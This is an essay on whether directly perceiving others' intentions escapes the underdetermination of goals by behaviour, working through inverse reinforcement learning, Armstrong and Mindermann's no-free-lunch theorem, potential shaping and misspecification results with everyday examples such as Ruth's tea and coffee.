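# Whether direct perception of intentions escapes the underdetermination of goals by behaviour

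## Goals, behaviour and what it would mean to escape the problem

Behaviour underdetermines goals because the same actions fit many combinations of what someone wants and how well they pursue it. Economists who derive preferences from choices deal with this problem by assuming that people choose rationally. Computer scientists face it in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. Some philosophers and psychologists think that ordinary people rarely face the problem, because we often directly see what others intend. Whether that view escapes the problem depends on what "goal" means and what would count as escaping it.

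A man at a kitchen table reaches for a bottle of beer. His goal may be to drink it, to pour it for a guest, or to put it where a child can't get at it. He may instead want the lemonade next to it and have misread the label, or he may very much want to keep a promise to himself to stop drinking but be bad at resisting whatever is in front of him. In these last two cases, the reach is a poor guide to what he wants, because a false belief or weak self-control leads him to act against it. A guest's empty glass makes it more likely that he means to pour the beer for the guest, but only if he has noticed the glass and acts sensibly on what he notices.

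### The pieces of the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give these pieces exact names. A policy specifies what a person does in every situation. For the man at the table, it includes "take the beer if it is on the table" and "don't go down to the cellar for it". A reward function describes what he wants by giving each action in each situation a number, between −1 and 1 in their version. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy. An ideal planner always picks the best available action. A human planner includes forgetting, giving in to temptation and misjudging odds, none of which belongs to the reward function. A decomposition is a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy.

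Here are two decompositions of the same small policy. In the first, the man likes beer and dislikes stairs, and his planner picks the option with the highest value. In the second, he wants to stay sober, but his planner adds 1 to the value of taking anything within arm's reach before it picks.

| Situation | Action | Reward if he likes beer | Reward if he wants to stay sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle on the table | take it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
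| Bottle on the table | leave it | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bottle in the cellar | fetch it | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bottle in the cellar | stay put | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On the first reading, he takes the bottle on the table because 0.8 is greater than 0.1, and leaves the one in the cellar because −0.3 is less than 0.1. On the second, he takes the bottle in front of him because 0.2 plus the bonus of 1 is greater than 0.9, and leaves the one in the cellar because it gets no bonus and 0.2 is less than 0.9. His behaviour is the same on both readings, but a friend who wants to help him should carry the beer upstairs on the first and clear the table on the second.

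A third situation might separate these two readings, but other readings would then fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so watching longer would add nothing. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that even then, any reward function remains possible.

An observer favours one reading over the other because of his prior, which is how probable he considers each reading before he sees the evidence. Suppose he has known many contented drinkers and few struggling ones, and starts at nine to one for the first reading. Both readings predict the behaviour equally well, so after watching he is still at nine to one.

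Some differences between reward functions are harmless. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function's numbers to syntax, which gets its meaning from the preferences it stands for. Under the standard axioms of rational choice, a preference ordering fixes the numbers only up to multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding another constant, and it doesn't matter which version an observer recovers. The difference between the two columns of the table does matter, because they rank taking the bottle and leaving it in opposite orders.

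### Two families of answer

Much research on how people understand one another assumes that wants and beliefs are hidden behind behaviour, so an observer has to infer them by working backwards from a movement to its most likely cause, using some model of how wants produce movements. A current example is *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which describes a computer model that infers a simulated agent's desire, belief and destination from its path. The first steps of a path fit several explanations, and the model chooses among them using regularities learned from agents' preferences and past routes. The paper also assumes that an agent with a destination takes close to the shortest route there, and it states that strongly irrational routes would break the link between intention and behaviour. In the terms above, this approach fixes most of the planner in advance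 and then infers the goal.

Direct perception is the rival view that we sometimes perceive another person's mental state without inferring it from behaviour. In *Direct Social Perception*, Krueger (2018) describes seeing a friend's desire for a beer as the friend opens the refrigerator and reaches for a bottle, a case very like that of the man at the table.

The view has three main versions. Phenomenologists such as Gallagher, Zahavi and Krueger, who start from the structure of experience, hold that expressive behaviour can be part of a mental state, so that anyone who sees the behaviour sees part of the state. Ecological psychologists, who follow James Gibson, hold that in an animal's normal surroundings a pattern of stimulation can have only one possible source. They call this lawful relation specification, and hold that a perceiver need only pick up the pattern. Defenders of motor resonance,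 also known as direct matching, hold that watching an action activates observers' own motor systems as if they were performing the same action, and that this is how observers grasp its goal.

Motor resonance fits awkwardly among accounts of direct perception. "Direct" here describes a route through the brain, and Jacob (2008), a critic of the idea, describes that route in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?* as running backwards from the perceived movement to the intention. That looks much like the inference the other accounts want to avoid. Motor resonance also faces a smaller version of the underdetermination problem. Hilt, Gueugneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation* that different sets of motor commands can produce the same movement of several joints, so an observer's brain can't identify the commands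 from the movement alone.

### What "goal" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a goal is the immediate outcome of a movement: to drink, to pour, to pass the bottle across the table. Here there is good reason to think that movement itself carries information. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, describe an experiment in which people grasped a bottle in order to pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone. Those who meant to pour extended their middle and ring fingers more than the rest did. The difference lies in the kinematics, the measurable form of the movement such as its speed, path and grip opening. (These researchers use "goal" for the object that the hand grasps and "intention" for the plan of the whole action, which is worth remembering when comparing their claims with anyone else's.)

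A goal can also be the further intention behind an action. Ansuini and colleagues illustrate this with Dr Jekyll, who picks up a scalpel to cure a patient, and Mr Hyde, who picks up the same one to cause pain. They propose that an onlooker could tell the two apart from the grasp alone, even if both men were in an operating theatre. The proposal is bold, because the experiments behind it compared such things as pouring with moving, and cooperating with competing, which are quite different from curing and harming.

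In the widest sense, which the proofs use, a goal is a reward function that assigns values even to situations that may never come up. For the man, this raises questions such as whether he would take wine if there were no beer, and whether he would drink alone or if his doctor had just telephoned. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask similar questions about a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. They ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, and whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only later or if someone put the cheese in a different maze. We can't answer any of these questions from one run through one maze.

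An observer sometimes has to look beyond the behaviour at hand even to tell whether a movement has a goal at all. Abel and Ho describe the classic test, in which a rat learns to run to water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. Until the water moves, goal-directed running and habitual running look the same. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, researchers take that as evidence of a goal; if it keeps going there, they attribute the running to habit.

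Identifying the immediate outcome someone is aiming at does not identify their reward function, though several claims for direct perception make it easy to assume that it does. On both readings in the table, the man is reaching for the beer in order to drink it. An observer who sees this with perfect accuracy, whether by inference, direct perception or any other means, still has no reason to prefer one column to the other. Seeing his further intention may not help either, since he may be drinking to relax on both readings. The columns differ in what he would choose if his planner didn't interfere, and knowing that he is reaching for the beer in order to drink it doesn't settle that.

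A separate problem is that observed behaviour may not determine how an agent will behave in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, measure this gap under assumptions that favour the observer. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each does to the patients it normally sees. The observer knows these effects too, and knows which outcome the system is trying to maximise. Then a new group of patients arrives who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the data so far. Under one, the second treatment would succeed in four-fifths of the new patients and the first in one-fifth. Under the other, the first would succeed in four-fifths and the second in two-fifths. So the observer can't tell which treatment the system will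 choose, even though they know its goal.

Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which past behaviour rules out some choices in a new setting. An observer can usually rule out more when the new condition was already common in the old data. But to get from a glimpse of someone reaching to a reward function, the observer has to infer the person's whole policy from that sample, and then infer the want behind the policy.

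### Three verdicts and how to test for them

An account of direct perception can dissolve the problem, relocate it or ignore it. Which of these it does can depend on the sense of "goal", so an account might succeed with drinking and pouring but not help with the table's two columns.

An account dissolves the problem if the evidence determines the goal with no added premise. This is a demanding test, because a single goal must remain after we remove every assumption that the observation didn't supply, including assumptions about how competent the person is or how normal the surroundings are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal: the observer sees everything, the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments,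 and the observer can design those environments at will. Such experiments don't pass the test, because they assume optimality and perfect generalisation rather than observing them.

An account could also dissolve the problem by showing that the question rests on a mistake. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this when they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measure of it only reflects how well a formal model fits the system. If they are right, there may be no single correct goal for behaviour to underdetermine. This is quite plausible for fine distinctions, since perhaps nothing settles whether the mouse wants this cheese or cheese in general. It is much harder to believe about the beer drinker, whose friend has to do one thing or the other and can get it badly wrong. Anyone who calls the question a mistake must explain what the friend would then be wrong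 about.

A different dissolution is easy to confuse with this one. Krueger argues that the traditional problem of other minds, how we can know about minds we never observe, disappears once we deny that mental states are unobservable. Suppose he is right. The friend in the kitchen already assumes that the man has wants, and may even see part of one in the reach, but he still has to work out which want it is. A defender of direct perception could answer that a reluctant drinker looks reluctant. Perhaps he does, but that answer relies on further evidence, and someone still has to justify reading a slow hand as reluctance rather than tiredness.

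An account relocates the problem rather than escaping it if the evidence fixes the goal only given some constraint, whether in the observer, the species, the training data or the environment. The test is whether a different goal fits when the constraint changes and the movement stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann expect people to rely on a constraint of this kind. Humans often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. Since the theorem applies to humans too, they must share priors that they did not learn from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Motor resonance seems to depend on such an assumption too. *Unconscious Effects of Action on Perception* describes a version in which observers recover the goals they themselves had when they made the same movement, which works only as far as other people resemble them.

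The perceiver need not represent the constraint. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, objects to treating environmental regularities as priors, because a prior is a belief inside the perceiver, whereas an ecological constraint is a fact about the world to which perception has adapted. This distinction matters for psychology but matters less to whether direct perception escapes underdetermination, because a reading that is right only where certain facts hold will fail where they don't, whether or not anyone represents those facts. Still, an observer who stays within the range of a reliable constraint may read people correctly all his life.

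An account doesn't address the problem if it explains how perceiving another's intention feels, or how the brain does it, without explaining why one reading is right and its rivals are wrong. We can test this by supposing that the observer is mistaken and seeing whether anything in the account changes. Krueger acknowledges that phenomenology deals primarily with experience and doesn't set out to describe the underlying mechanisms, but a confident misreading can feel just as immediate as a correct one.

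In *Seeing mental states*, Becchio, Koul and colleagues (2018) propose to call perception of a mental state direct insofar as features of the behaviour predict the state that an observer *will perceive*. If a feint fools every onlooker in the same way, their perception counts as direct by this definition, even though they are all wrong about the intention. Their experiments address the problem better than the definition does, because they first measure whether movements carry information about the intention the person actually had. A statistical classifier scored 0.79 at distinguishing the movements of people reaching for a bottle in order to pour, place, drink or pass. That result bears on which interpretation of the behaviour is correct, at least for immediate outcomes and with four possibilities fixed in advance.

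## What the proofs say about recovering goals from behaviour

Even an observer who knows exactly how someone turns wants into actions can't recover everything about those wants from behaviour. The remaining ambiguity is limited, though, and watching the person in changed surroundings can often resolve it. The ambiguity is much greater when the observer also has to work out how competent the person is, because every reward function then fits the behaviour under some assumption about competence.

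### A known planner

Economists and computer scientists have worked on the easier case separately for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and show that they have arrived at nearly the same model of a person. In this model people are noisily rational. They usually take the action with the highest long-run value but sometimes take a worse one, and they do so more often when the difference is small. The probability that someone takes action a in situation s is

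π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person can do next. The sum is over every action b available to her.

Economists attribute the noise in people's choices to passing tastes that only the chooser knows about, so someone who usually orders coffee and today orders tea really did want tea today. Computer scientists instead assume that people put some value on varying their choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two explanations produce identical behaviour, so no record of choices can show which is right.

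Suppose the observer has the right planner, knows where each action leads, and knows the discount factor β, which says how much the next step counts relative to the present one. The ambiguity that remains has an exact form, called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation, and change the reward function to

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the situations to which the action may lead. The new reward function produces exactly the same choices as the old one.

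Suppose Ruth is at home and can either make tea or walk to a café, where she can order coffee or tea. Her choices end once she has a drink, and β is 0.9.

| Situation | Action | Dislikes the walk, likes the drinks | Loves the walk, dislikes café drinks | Tea set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | make tea | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Home | walk to the café | −1 | 8 | −0.3 |
| Café | order coffee | 4 | −6 | 1 |
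| Café | order tea | 3 | −7 | 0 |

Under all three reward functions, Ruth walks to the café on about 71% of days, and once there she orders coffee about 73% of the time. Setting Φ to −10 at the café and 0 at home turns the first reward function into the second. This lowers the reward for every action at the café by 10 and raises the reward for walking there by 9. Both drinks lose the same amount, so her choice between them doesn't change. Her choice at home doesn't change either, because the later loss of 10 is worth 9 after discounting, and the 9 added to the walk cancels it.

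*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the plainest case of this kind, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Kang also sets out the converse, which the economists Magnac and Thesmar established in 2002. If two reward functions produce the same choices under the same planner, discount factor and surroundings, they differ by a term of the form above, so the ambiguity is large but limited to such terms.

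The underdetermination is also harmless for some purposes. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out that the logarithm of Ruth's choice probabilities is itself one of the equivalent reward functions. It is a nearly empty account of what she wants, since it only restates her habits. Yet it correctly measures how much better one way of behaving would serve her than another, as long as her discount factor and surroundings stay the same. But helping someone often means changing her surroundings, as the friend does by carrying the beer upstairs.

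Changing the surroundings can also separate the columns. Suppose the café is shut, Ruth knows it, and a walk there ends the outing without a drink. With the first set of wants, she sets out on about 5% of days, while with the second, which includes liking the walk itself, she sets out on more than 99%. Rawat and Rust report a general theorem from 2021 that an observer who watches the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can recover the reward function up to a constant. The theorem applies only if Ruth chooses in the same noisily rational way in both environments. If shut cafés made her act strangely, the observer would learn little about her wants from the comparison.

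The other common repair is to assume that one reward in each situation is known. In Kang's example, a study of bus maintenance, it is the cost of replacing an engine. The differences between long-run values can be calculated from the ratios of the choice probabilities, the known reward fixes their level, and the remaining rewards can then be calculated. Kang calls this a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, as the last column of the table shows. With the reward for tea set to zero, the model fits Ruth's behaviour perfectly. But a cup of tea is then worth no more than going without, so the model predicts that she will walk to the shut café on 43% of days.

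More data of the same kind doesn't help with any of this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure weights each error by how strongly the demonstrations bear on it. Differences that never show up in choices get no weight, so watching Ruth for longer wouldn't tell an observer which of the three columns is hers.

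So far the observer has also known what Ruth believes her actions will lead to. Rawat and Rust note that economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer can instead assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferred what servers believed about the effect of serving in different directions. It is reasonable to assume that professionals want to win a match, but no one can assume as safely what Ruth wants from her breakfast.

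A preference for simple explanations can also pick out one reward function. Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards change over time, and look for the reward function that switches least often or uses the fewest features. Their methods recover rewards accurately in small simulated worlds, but only because they fix the planner in advance.

### An unknown planner

Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary as well, while the observer still knows the whole policy. Their no-free-lunch theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The theorem holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

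The second half of the theorem says that any planner capable of producing the policy at all does so from some reward function. So the only planners that the behaviour excludes are those that could never produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it is. Its importance is clearer from what an observer would need in order to weigh one reward function R against another. The probability of the policy π given R is

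P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners p. An observer can't calculate this without P(p), a prior over planners, and the behaviour doesn't supply one.

The later argument relies mostly on a few decompositions. Suppose Ruth drinks tea every morning and coffee every afternoon. Her friends sensibly explain that she prefers coffee, but in the mornings she is half asleep and copies her husband, who drinks tea. The table lists this explanation with four rivals, giving the rewards for tea and coffee in that order.

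| Decomposition | How she chooses | Morning rewards | Afternoon rewards | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible (p, R) | takes the better drink, but copies her husband in the mornings | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6 | coffee both times |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | tea in the mornings and coffee in the afternoons, whatever she wants | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | anything |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | takes the drink with the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | tea, then coffee |
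| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | takes the drink with the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | coffee, then tea |
| Reversed (−p, −R) | takes the worse drink, but copies her husband in the mornings | −0.2, −0.6 | −0.2, −0.6 | tea both times |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second, third and fourth rows degenerate pairs. In the indifferent pair, the planner contains all the information about Ruth's behaviour, and she wants nothing. In the greedy pair, the reward function contains all of it, giving 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function, so she makes a mistake every time.

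The reversed pair is more disturbing, because it keeps all the structure of the friends' explanation. The planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If −p is given the negative of Ruth's true reward function, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is unchanged. On this reading she prefers tea, gets it in the mornings only because she copies her husband, and chooses against her own preference every afternoon. Every possible combination of drinks is the best one for Ruth according to at least one of the five rows.

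A new situation would not expose the reversed reading, because it and the friends' reading are the same function from situations to actions. Suppose Ruth's husband goes away for a week and she starts drinking coffee in the mornings, as her friends predicted. The reversed reading also predicts this, since a woman who always takes the worse drink will, with nobody to copy, take coffee, because −0.6 is lower than −0.2.

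The degenerate pairs account for the husband's absence more easily, because they start from the complete policy, which already includes "coffee when he is away". An observer who had seen only ordinary weeks could fairly object that the pairs predict nothing, but that objection concerns incomplete knowledge of Ruth's behaviour, which the theorem sets aside. Closing the café separated the earlier columns because they shared a planner. Once the planner can vary, it can produce any behaviour when the café is shut or the husband is away.

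Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same reasoning to manipulation. Ruth's policy also covers situations where someone has drugged or deceived her. Suppose a drug makes her pour away her coffee. In one decomposition, she still wants coffee but has lost control of herself. In another, she is fully rational and wants to pour it away when drugged. An observer who insists that people are always rational has to accept the second.

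How much can this ignorance cost? Define the regret of a helper's policy as the gap between the best outcome available and the outcome the helper actually achieves, measured by the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann carry over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

For any policy π the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, is at least half that of the worst policy. This is because the best policy under any reward function R is the worst under its negative, −R. The helper's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is at least half that difference.

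Suppose each of Ruth's two daily drinks scores 1 if it is the one she wants and −1 if it isn't. The best day scores 2 and the worst −2, so the largest possible regret is 4. A helper who always brings coffee risks a regret of 4. A helper who tosses a coin for each drink averages 0 whatever Ruth wants, so the expected regret is 2. By the theorem, no helper can guarantee a lower expected regret, even one who knows everything about how Ruth behaves.

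That is a worst case over every reward function, including implausible ones. A helper who thinks some reward functions are more probable than others can expect to do better, but needs a source for those probabilities.

### Simplicity as a prior

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not let us recover goals from behaviour, although it usually solves problems of this type. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the same set of points, but choosing a smooth one generally works well. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of a thing.

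Their argument starts with the simplest decomposition, whatever that is. A short instruction to apply its planner to its reward function gives the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward is" or "give a reward of 1 to whatever this policy does, then choose the action with the highest reward". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest decomposition. In Ruth's case, one uses her friends' story to work out what she drinks and when, then discards the story.

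Propositions 7 and 8 are both proved for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning those in which these conversions never add more than a small amount c to the length of a program. Proposition 7 is that all three degenerate pairs are within c of the length of the shortest decomposition. Proposition 8 is that a decomposition and its reversal also differ in length by at most c, because flipping both signs is one short step and repeating it restores the original.

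Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but can't prove, that the sensible decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones (the ninth of their numbered results). They argue for this on several grounds. One is that a sensible account of a person has to specify exactly how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

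By itself, this shows only that people are complicated, and a complete policy is complicated too. A more important argument is that a sensible decomposition contains information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann point to studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. If sensible judges differ over the same behaviour, a particular judge's verdict must depend partly on the judge. This is good evidence that people's verdicts add information that isn't in the behaviour, though we would also expect such disagreement if some questions about what people want have no definite answer. A last argument, that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without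 finding one, is suggestive at best.

Propositions 7 and 8 are enough to show that an observer can't identify what Ruth wants from simplicity alone, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, preferring simplicity pushes the observer towards a wrong answer. If it is false, the sensible decomposition is about as short as the degenerate ones, so the observer can't choose between them on simplicity.

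Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much either. One could count running time as well as length, since the greedy pair's planner has to run the whole policy once for each possible action. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the planner can read the reward function's program, it can skip the repetition and run almost as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, Ruth could be indifferent in the mornings, when she drinks tea by reflex, and greedy in the afternoons, when her reward function gives 1 to coffee.

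### Attempts to block the result

The result depends on the language being "reasonable", and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that it is false in some languages. In one, the single symbol 0 might stand for the friends' account of Ruth, while every rival takes millions of symbols to write. There is no accepted definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also give too little attention to the small amount c, which could make a large difference in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability. If "take the lowest" takes ten more digits to write than "take the highest", the sensible reading of Ruth could be about a thousand times more probable than the reversed one, although the two would count as comparable under Proposition 8.

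This criticism of Proposition 8 is fair, but it doesn't help the observer much. An observer who chooses a language in which maximising has a short description and minimising a long one is assuming that people tend to get what they want, and that assumption didn't come from behaviour. The choice also doesn't count against the greedy pair, whose planner maximises too. Human brains may well come with something like a language in which sensible readings of other people are short. In that case the language is the prior, and we need to ask how the brain acquired it and where it fails.

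A more philosophical complaint is that the reversed reading is only a play on words. If no possible behaviour distinguishes a woman who wants coffee from one who wants tea but always acts against that want, perhaps there is no difference between them. On this view, we should tie the word "want" to something observable and not discuss wants that never show.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want money, have calculated the odds from the cards, and expect to win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, have judged his hand from his confidence, and expect to lose. The two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead to the same action. If we could read the program she was running,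 we could tell which explanation was right, because one program estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner.

So opposite wants behind the same behaviour can really differ, and something observable other than the policy may reveal the difference. An observer would still have to interpret that evidence. Alice's program is easy to read because its variables have names such as "probability of winning", but a brain has no such labels, so the observer has to decide which activity stands for an estimate and which for a want. The complaint is right that wants should connect to evidence, but accepting it means giving up on recovering them from behaviour alone. The observer also needs a premise about how the further evidence depends on what the person wants.

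One could instead exclude the bad decompositions by definition. An agent is surely something whose goals affect what it does, which rules out the indifferent pair, whose planner would do the same whatever the reward. The other rivals remain, because in each of them a different reward function would lead to different behaviour. We might add that an agent must usually get what it wants. This excludes the anti-greedy pair and, for anyone who makes more good choices than bad ones, the reversed pair.

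The greedy pair remains, and it counts as the best agent of all because it succeeds every time. To exclude it, we would have to say that real agents sometimes fail, or that they want outcomes rather than merely to perform particular acts. Both claims are plausible for people, but they add normative assumptions to the definition about roughly how competent people are and what sort of thing they want. If a person really were as self-defeating as the reversed reading implies, we would wrongly classify her under this definition as wanting something else.

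Economists had the same problem when they tried to measure welfare from choices. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in the late 2000s that choices alone can't reveal mistakes, because any choice that looks like a mistake could be correct for someone with unusual tastes. They proposed adding explicit assumptions about which mistakes people make, then inferring the rest from choices.

The proofs cover any process, perceptual or otherwise, that takes in a policy and outputs a reward function. They therefore apply even if, as a defender of direct perception may object, people see what Ruth wants without inferring it. Suppose Ruth has a double who fits the reversed reading but behaves as Ruth does in every situation. Any such process gives the same answer for both women, so it is wrong about one of them. Perception can avoid this error only if it picks up something beyond the policy, which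 would be further evidence, or if people like the double don't exist in the world where it operates, which is a constraint of the kind that relocates the problem.

### A slightly wrong planner

Anyone who infers what a person wants from behaviour therefore has to assume a planner, and the assumption will never be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a small error in the assumed planner can lead to a large error about what the person wants.

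In this set-up, a true planner turns the true reward function into behaviour. The observer assumes a different planner and finds a reward function that this planner would turn into the same behaviour. The distance between the two reward functions ranges from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

In the first case, the observer is wrong only about the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models and in any environment where actions affect what happens next, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. This holds however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one.

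Potential shaping causes this because it can add huge terms to a reward function that cancel exactly at one discount factor but not at another. If the café's Φ were −1,000 rather than −10, the reward for walking there would rise by 900 and the reward for everything at the café would fall by 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel out when Ruth decides whether to leave home. At 0.89, they leave a remainder of 10, which outweighs her preferences about tea and coffee. The same problem arises when the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead, including when the person herself acts on slightly false beliefs.

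A third result is that, for any model in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with rewards, a tiny change in the observed policy can nearly reverse the inferred reward function. For example, someone who barely prefers coffee to tea might choose coffee 51% of the time. If an observer mistakenly records 49%, they will conclude that she prefers tea.

These results are about guarantees, and they are less alarming for everyday purposes than they sound. The person who chose coffee 51% of the time hardly cares which drink she gets, but Skalse and Abate's distance ignores how strongly people care, so it counts getting her preference wrong as a total error. The results on discounting and on where actions lead depend on reward functions with enormous terms that cancel out, which few people are likely to have. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions in advance might avoid some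 of the problems, provided that the true one isn't among them. This adds an assumption about what people want, though a mild one.

In the standard noisy models, an observer who misjudges how noisy a person's choices are will still rank her options correctly. If Ruth picks coffee 73% of the time, the observer may misjudge whether she likes it a lot and is careless or likes it a little and is careful, but either way she prefers coffee. Misjudging the direction of someone's errors, however, can make the ranking wrong. Ruth's copying pushes her towards tea every morning, and an observer who treats it as noise will wrongly conclude that she likes tea at breakfast.

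*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways researchers have tried to reduce such errors. Some add known biases to the model by hand, and others try to learn the planner from data. The second approach doesn't avoid the theorem, because the learner must start with some assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person with systematic biases. If it started instead with a planner that reliably does the opposite of what the person wants, it could fit the same data just as well.

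## What the proofs say when expressions and response times are added

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies when an observer uses Ruth's expressions as well as her choices to infer her goals. Ruth smiles at her afternoon coffee and frowns if a waiter brings tea by mistake. The theorem puts no limit on what counts as an action, so we can treat each action and the expression that accompanies it as a single action.

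Ruth's friends now explain her behaviour by saying that she prefers coffee, goes after what she likes, and smiles when she is pleased. The reversed pair describes a woman who dislikes coffee, seeks what she dislikes, and smiles when she is displeased. Both readings produce the same drinks and the same smiles in every situation, so watching her face for longer wouldn't show which is right. The degenerate pairs also still fit her behaviour. A planner can produce the smiles whatever the reward function is, and a reward function can give 1 to smiling over coffee as easily as to drinking it. Real smiles are irregular, but this doesn't rule out a planner that ignores the reward, because such a planner can produce a smile eight times in ten as easily as every time.

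### What a smile is worth

Almost everyone rejects the reversed reading because we assume that people tend to smile when they get what they want. This is a linking assumption, a premise about how a signal depends on what the person wants. It is easy to overlook because, once we make it, the evidence accumulates very quickly.

Suppose an observer gives equal probability to a reward function on which Ruth likes her drink and to its reverse. He assumes that she smiles with probability 0.8 if she likes the drink and 0.3 if she doesn't. After one smile, the probability that she likes it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. After three independent smiles, it is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³), or 0.95. The table gives these figures under other assumptions about the link between liking and smiling.

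| What the observer assumes about smiles | Probability she likes the drink after one smile | After three smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Likelier when she is pleased | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Likelier when she is displeased | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Either, at even odds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Either, at nine to one for "pleased" | 0.68 | 0.86 |

In the third row, the observer could watch a thousand smiles and still be at 0.5. In the last row, he could watch a thousand and never get above 0.9. Both versions of the link predict a run of smiles equally well, so the smiles don't change his odds between them, and he can't become surer of what Ruth wants than he was of what smiling means. (The word "independent" matters as well. If Ruth smiles three times because someone is filming her, the three smiles are worth no more than one.)

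Choices and smiles can check each other to some extent. If Ruth went out of her way to get coffee and then frowned at every cup, either her choices or her face would be misleading. When they agree, the observer can rule out that exactly one of them is reversed, which leaves both or neither. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of being reversed, agreement would make the friends' reading 81 times as probable as the reading on which both are reversed. That large gain depends on the two reversals being independent. In the reversed pair, a single minus sign in front of the planner reverses both her choices and her smiles. If that has a one-in-ten chance, the odds stay at nine to one however well the two agree.

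### Regret and other emotions as assumptions

Armstrong explored this approach in two blog posts in 2017. In the first, *Normative assumptions: regret*, he proposes to assume that people's feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about their rewards. Because no observation can establish this normative assumption, he regards such assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a means of discovering one that was already there.

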